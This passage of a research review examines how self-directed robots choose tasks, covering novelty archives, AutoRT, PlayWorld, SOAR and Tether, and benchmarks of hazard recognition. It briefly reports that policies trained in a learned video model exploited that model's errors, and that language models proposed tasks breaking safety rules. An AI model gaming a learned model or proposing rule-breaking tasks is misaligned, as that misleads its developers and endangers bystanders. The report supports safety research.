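Randomness can have a similar effect. If a task succeeds by chance half the time, and a program compares the last 20 attempts with the 20 before, the two success rates will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average. The program would treat that difference as progress even though the robot has learned nothing. Gaven and colleagues' method should reduce the problem by combining evidence from similar goals, but Little-Zoo is deterministic, so they did not test it with random outcomes.

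### A kitchen with no ordinary tasks left

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a robot arm works at a kitchen counter with a mug, a sponge, an apple, a drawer, a knife, a full kettle and a wall socket. Its language model proposes each of 49 ordinary tasks, such as putting the sponge in the drawer, 2% of the time. It proposes cutting the apple with the knife 1% of the time, pouring from the kettle 0.8% of the time, and pushing a fork into the socket 0.2% of the time. An archive blocks every task the robot has already attempted.

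| Ordinary tasks already in the archive | Chance that the next accepted task is one of the three risky ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 40 | 10% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 49 | 100% |

The table is for a robot that has not yet attempted any of the risky tasks. When no ordinary tasks remain, the knife has a 50% chance of coming next, the kettle 40% and the socket 10%. Once the robot has tried the knife and the kettle, only the socket is left. The language model's bias toward safe tasks never changes, but the archive gradually removes the most likely tasks.

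A real language model could go beyond the 49 ordinary tasks by proposing minor variations, such as putting the apple to the left of the mug and then to the right. If it had 100 such variations, each as likely as an ordinary task, the chance of a risky proposal would fall back to about 1%. But a filter like OMNI's is designed to suppress minor variations. If the filter multiplied their weight by 0.001 and left the risky tasks alone, the chance would rise to 91%.

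A good filter would probably not let all three tasks through. Pushing a fork into a socket teaches the robot nothing useful, so a language model could reject it as not worth learning. Cutting and pouring are useful skills that differ from everything in the archive, so they would probably pass. The risk then depends on whether the executor can handle a knife or a full kettle safely, which comparing written tasks cannot establish.

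The drift also depends on how soon the archive marks a task as finished. If it does so after one attempt, the robot runs out of ordinary tasks while it is still clumsy. If the system keeps a task available while the robot's success rate is improving, the robot gets more practice with the sponge and the mug before it reaches the knife. New objects on the counter would also delay the drift, if they are safe to handle.

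## What self-directed robots have attempted: AutoRT and PlayWorld

When a robot works from a written task list, a proposed task is hazardous if doing it exactly as written would endanger someone or something, such as pushing a fork into a socket. Execution is hazardous if a harmless task goes wrong, such as when the robot drops a cup on the way to the sink. A filter that checks the list can block the fork task, but it can't tell from "put the cup in the sink" that the robot will drop the cup. In four projects where physical robots performed tasks largely on their own, nearly all the mishaps that researchers describe came from execution.

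### A fleet of robots in working offices

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project in which 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months. Each robot had one arm and a camera, usually on a wheeled base, and more than 20 ran at once at peak times. The robots worked in offices, kitchens and cafeterias in four buildings where people were also moving about. One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones.

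In AutoRT, a mobile robot first drove to a promising spot, where the system described the scene and proposed tasks. The system then queried a language model again, which either rejected each task or assigned it to one of three executors, one of which was a person with remote controls. The system chose at random among the accepted tasks.

| Executor | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Script that picks up a named object | 73,293 | 21% |
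| Person operating the robot remotely | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2, a learned policy | 936 | 4.7% |

About 95% of the attempts were therefore requests such as "pick orange", and roughly 58,000 of those failed. The researchers do not sort the failures by outcome, so a gripper that closed on air counts the same as a can knocked to the floor, and they give no figures for damage. Still, these simple requests gave the robots by far the most opportunities for an accident. People had also included at least one rough action, "knock down", among the standard task types in the prompt for RT-2.

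### Where AutoRT looked for novelty

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how the robots chose where to go. According to the main text, they favoured places whose objects differed most from the average of those already seen, which would amount to a novelty bonus. The appendix gives a formula that does the opposite. It compares each object with the average of about 70 familiar names, such as "apple" and "sponge", and favours places with similar objects, because the researchers wanted easier tasks:

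score = (similarity − lowest similarity) / (highest similarity − lowest similarity)

Suppose the similarities in a building range from 0.4 to 0.9. A sponge with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.8, and a fire extinguisher with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.2, so the robot is four times as likely to visit the sponge. The appendix is more specific and explains its purpose, so it is probably the better guide to what the robots did. The list of names also includes "human" and "socket", so the familiar objects the robots favoured were not necessarily safe.

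Novelty played a clearer part in how Ahn and colleagues judged success. They wanted varied data, so they measured how much each new attempt differed from earlier ones. An image model turned the pictures from an attempt into a list of numbers, and a program calculated the distance from that list to the nearest of 1,000 cluster centres. This distance resembles the score in novelty search, but the robots' policies were not trained to increase it.

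In a small pilot, the robot spoke its diversity score aloud after each attempt, and the supervisor rearranged the scene to raise it. The resulting scenes had crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects balanced on chairs. The researchers do not report whether these scenes led to more accidents, but the pilot shows that a diversity score can favour disorder even when a person with ordinary common sense is trying to raise it.

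The prompt for human-operated attempts contained the most direct request for novelty. Tasks had to be useful and involve "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions", such as putting a key in a lock, rather than "boring pick and place". Only 4% of attempts used this prompt, and the person controlling the arm could refuse the task.

### What the language model proposed

The prompts also contained rules, which Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. These barred tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects, electrical objects or anything heavier than a book. The paper's main text also mentions fragile objects, but the printed rules do not, so they would have allowed a request to lift a drinking glass. When the team asked how to clean up one messy scene, the unfiltered proposals included putting a glass in the dishwasher and unplugging a cable. Both are sensible chores, but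 unplugging the cable breaks the rule about electrical objects.

The researchers checked all 259 tasks that the system had proposed in 64 scenes and judged 31 (12%) to be unsafe or beyond the robot's abilities. The filter rejected 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable tasks, which left 14 unsuitable tasks among the 214 that passed. All 14 came from the prompt for human-operated attempts, and the operators refused them all. Ahn and colleagues blame the requirement that tasks from this prompt be highly diverse.

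This is some evidence that asking for novelty produces worse proposals, but the prompts also differed in how much freedom they gave. The script's prompt allowed only the word "pick" and the name of an object, so it was unlikely to produce a dangerous proposal. The paper does not break down the 259 tasks by prompt or separate the unsafe tasks from the impossible ones. Staff also removed objects that were unsafe for a robot during regular operation, so the language model probably had fewer chances to propose something dangerous than it would in an ordinary kitchen.

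In a separate test, the team set up five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. They compared three prompts: the usual request for creative tasks with the rules, the same request without the rules, and a prompt without the rules that gave examples of harmful tasks to imitate, such as poking a person with a pen. For each prompt, the table gives the share of about 50 proposed tasks that were both safe and feasible.

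| Filter | Prompt asking for harmful tasks | Creative prompt without rules | Creative prompt with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 18% | 70% |
| Filter without rules | 26% | 15% | 67% |
| Filter with rules | 87% | 57% | 83% |

Without rules, the creative prompt did no better than the one that asked for harm. The scenes explain much of this result. If a table holds scissors and a fire extinguisher, almost any task involving them breaks a rule. In a published example with those objects, even the prompt asking for harm mostly produced ordinary uses, such as cutting paper, opening a package and reading the extinguisher's label. The language model's proposals seem to have depended more on the objects present than on any tendency toward destruction.

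The rules raised the share of acceptable proposals from 18% to 70% before any filtering. Even with rules in both the prompt and the filter, 5 of the 30 tasks that passed were unsuitable. The team never removed only the request for creativity, so the test measures the effect of the rules but not of seeking novelty.

### Ordinary requests, varied accidents

Yin, Mei and colleagues at Princeton (2026) wanted variety for a different reason. In *PlayWorld*, they trained a video model to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. Such models often make mistakes when the robot touches something, for instance by showing an object duplicating as the gripper closes. The researchers suspected that the usual training data contained too few failures, because people who demonstrate a task mostly succeed at it. They therefore let a robot arm play for a total of 30 hours, including unsupervised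 stretches of up to eight hours.

PlayWorld says that, in theory, the ideal robot would seek out whatever the video model was most uncertain about, but it rejects this approach as unreliable in practice. The model's uncertainty changes as it learns, which makes it an unstable reward, and the team would have to keep retraining the model while the robot worked. The signal can also drift in ways that "complicate monitoring and safety". For example, if the model were most uncertain about towels on Monday and about stacked blocks on Tuesday, a supervisor who approved of Monday's behaviour would have little idea what the robot would do the next day.

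PlayWorld instead uses a vision-language model to propose tasks. The prompt includes the instruction to "randomly manipulate/arrange objects on the table" and suggestions of ordinary tasks, such as putting one object on another. The objects were a bowl with a carrot and a toy polar bear, a pair of blocks, and a towel. If an object leaves a marked square, the model must propose moving it back towards the centre. This rule works against the pull towards edges that Bucher and colleagues saw in their curiosity-driven arm. Joint limits also prevented drastic movements, but they did not involve any estimate of harm, as the limits in constrained exploration do.

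The play nevertheless produced collisions, slips and missed grasps. The requests were harmless, so the variety came mainly from the executor, a general-purpose robot policy called π0.5. It handles familiar instructions such as "pick up the object" well, but an unusual verb or description can change its behaviour a lot. Yin and colleagues therefore encouraged the proposer to vary its wording. "Put the carrot in the white bowl" might become "slide the carrot near the beige container", and the robot might then push the carrot into the bowl or close its gripper in the wrong place.

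Objects also moved to new positions as play went on, which added to the variety. The researchers don't report how many accidents followed reworded instructions and how many followed familiar ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mechanism still matters for safety, because neither version of the carrot request contains anything that a task filter should reject, yet the robot could have broken the bowl while following either one if the bowl had been made of thin glass.

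The prompt tells the proposer to ignore anything that is not on the table, which would include a person standing beside it. This instruction would also need to change outside a laboratory.

A comparison of video models gives indirect evidence that the play data contained useful mishaps. Yin and colleagues trained three models on six hours of data each, one on human demonstrations, one on people playing freely with the robot's controls, and one on robot play. They tested the models on 533 clips from other sources, mostly recordings of more than 20 robot policies. The table gives the error in the predicted images (lower is better).

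| Event in the clip | Human demonstrations | Human play | Robot play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

Compared with demonstrations, robot play reduced the error by only 2% for successful actions but by 13% to 18% for the three kinds of mishap. A robot that fumbles therefore produces data that careful human operators do not, which gives researchers a reason to value accidents even when the robot is not rewarded for them.

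### Rare events without repeat performances

Most of the 30 hours showed the arm moving through free space or repeating much the same behavior. A model trained equally on all of it would learn those movements well and the rare contacts badly. A curious robot would make more of the rare contacts, but Yin and colleagues changed how often the model trained on those already recorded.

PlayWorld first grouped images from successful demonstrations into clusters. It then sorted the play recordings into five ranks by their distance from the nearest cluster, with rank 1 most similar to the successful demonstrations and rank 5 least similar. Training started with mostly familiar clips and gradually shifted towards unusual ones.

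| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training examples at the start | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Share at the end | 10% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Suppose rank 5 contains 100 clips out of 10,000. By the end of training, those 100 clips supply a quarter of the examples, 25 times their share of the dataset. If one of them shows a block slipping out of the gripper, the model may train on that slip hundreds of times even though the robot dropped the block only once.

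Like AutoRT's diversity score, the calculation measures the distance from an image to the nearest cluster centre. Using it to choose recordings rather than actions removes the incentive to repeat an accident. The schedule slightly improved predictions for most kinds of event compared with the same 30 hours without it. For collisions, the error fell from 0.076 to 0.072.

The trained model can also replace some physical practice. Yin and colleagues used it to improve policies through imagined attempts, in which failures cause no physical damage. This raised success rates on the real robot by up to 65%. But the model made errors, and with too much imagined practice, policies sometimes learned to exploit them and performed worse on the real robot.

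For future work, PlayWorld proposes collecting data where the model is uncertain or has seen few examples, and designing play policies that deliberately target rare contacts. This would waste less time on repetitive play, but it would also bring back some of the incentive to seek novelty that PlayWorld avoids. The robot would cause slips and collisions on purpose, so its safety would depend more on the choice of objects and the limits on force.

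### Fixed lists and counting rules

In two other projects, people wrote the tasks and software chose which one to practise. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier one, SOAR, which ran five tabletop arms for several weeks. The researchers wrote the task lists themselves because their vision-language model might generate impossible tasks, such as opening a microwave out of the robot's reach. Typical tasks were putting a mushroom in a pot, closing a drawer and folding a cloth.

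The vision-language model worked out which listed tasks were possible in the current scene. The program then chose the one with the highest value of

√(log(N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of times the robot has tried the task, and N is the total number of tries across all currently possible tasks. N is the same for every candidate, so the least-tried task always has the highest value. If the robot has tried to move a carrot 99 times and a lemon 24 times, moving the lemon has twice the value. This is almost the same as a count-based novelty reward, but like the archive in OMNI-EPIC, it tracks written tasks instead of physical states.

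The novelty bonus could therefore only select among harmless requests, but attempts to carry them out still often failed. The system labelled 20,564 of its 30,582 recorded attempts as failures. The true number is probably higher, because a check of 546 attempts found that only 63% of those labelled successful had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues put up clear plastic barriers to keep objects from falling off the tables overnight. Training on the collected data raised the average success rate from 28% to 57%, so accidents on the same tasks should have become less common.

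*Tether* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project with one arm and six tasks. The robot moved a soft toy pineapple between a table, a shelf and a bowl, and moved the bowl between the table and the shelf. The program counted successes instead of attempts and chose each target task with probability proportional to e^(−successes). As written, this formula makes a task with three fewer successes than another about 20 times as likely to be the next target. A vision-language model then planned any steps needed to make the target task possible.

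This difference in counting matters for objects that can break. SOAR lowers a task's priority even after a failed attempt, whereas Tether doesn't count failures, so its robot keeps returning to tasks it has not yet managed. This balances the data efficiently when the object is a soft pineapple, but with a wine glass it would direct practice towards the task that breaks the most glasses.

Over about 26 hours, Tether made 1,946 attempts and succeeded in 1,085. People had to step in five times. In four cases the bowl had flipped upside down, and in the other the pineapple was too far back on the shelf. The bowl usually flipped after falling from the shelf, and a single arm could not normally turn it back over. Two other times, the robot righted it by accidentally squeezing it against the shelf.

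Earlier versions had crashed into the furniture and dropped objects on the floor, so the team added barriers around the workspace and a check that kept the arm within bounds. The executor created other hazards because it stretched a recorded human movement to fit the new positions of objects. If it matched the wrong parts of two images, the arm could collide with something, and covering a longer distance in the same time would make the arm move faster. Liang and colleagues added a second check on the matches and slowed the longer movements.

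None of this trouble came from the six requests. There were also more mishaps than the five interventions, since the robot recovered from many tipped bowls without help and the paper doesn't count those recoveries.

### What the teams did and did not compare

None of the four teams tested the same robot with both a novelty-seeking proposer and one that did not seek novelty. The 14 unsuitable tasks in AutoRT come closest to such a comparison. Yin and colleagues compared their robot's play only with human-collected data and reported no measurements of a robot that sought uncertainty.

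Ahn and colleagues compared their language model with a program that paired verbs and objects at random, which produced some nonsense such as "place electronics". Each generated 75 tasks, and 83% of the language model's were feasible, compared with 52% of the random ones. Asking the language model for tasks on a theme, such as gardening, lowered its figure slightly to 77%. These results support the view that language models tend towards sensible tasks, but the test measured whether tasks were possible, not whether they were safe.

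Researchers could test this directly with less effort than a seven-month deployment. They would keep the scene, rules and executor fixed, delete the sentence that asks for creative tasks, and count hazardous proposals separately from drops and hard contacts.

### How well models recognise physical danger

The value of a filter depends on whether the model behind it can recognise a hazard. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this ability called ASIMOV. Some questions come from hospital injury reports, such as one about using a vegetable slicer without its guard. Others use ordinary photographs to which an image generator has added a danger, such as a chainsaw on a table. The model must judge whether an instruction is undesirable in the situation presented.

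The model agreed with human judgements most often, 84.3% of the time, when it was given rules that a language model had written from such examples. It still answered about one question in six wrongly. Some of the generated rules cover how a task is carried out, such as those against dropping objects from a height or swinging the arm quickly near people. These rules can help a planner choose a gentler method, but they cannot stop an object from slipping.

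Sermanet and colleagues also noticed that models could often answer questions without the picture, so they added questions that depend on it, such as whether to place a finger under an object. AutoRT's filter would have struggled with these because its prompt contained the proposed tasks and the rules but no description of the scene. Without one, "Move the cup to the left" looks equally safe whether the space on the left is empty or has someone's hand in it.

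*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, which added tests of a robot's physical limits and of danger in video. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on rules for deployed robots, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all violated at least 30% of the constraints when they had to consider the robot's body, the physics and the images together. The models did worse with video than with text, which is a disadvantage for a robot that has to notice a hazard as it develops.

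Newer models still make many errors. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions about single moments and longer sequences of events, using 1,632 tasks. The best of its reference models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 56.1% on single moments and 61.5% on sequences. The new test requires more than a yes-or-no judgement, so scores below ASIMOV's 84.3% do not mean that models have become worse.

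Developers are also using such models to interrupt tasks in progress. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. This could prevent some injuries from ordinary tasks if the model detects the person in time, but it would help less when a glass is already slipping from the gripper.
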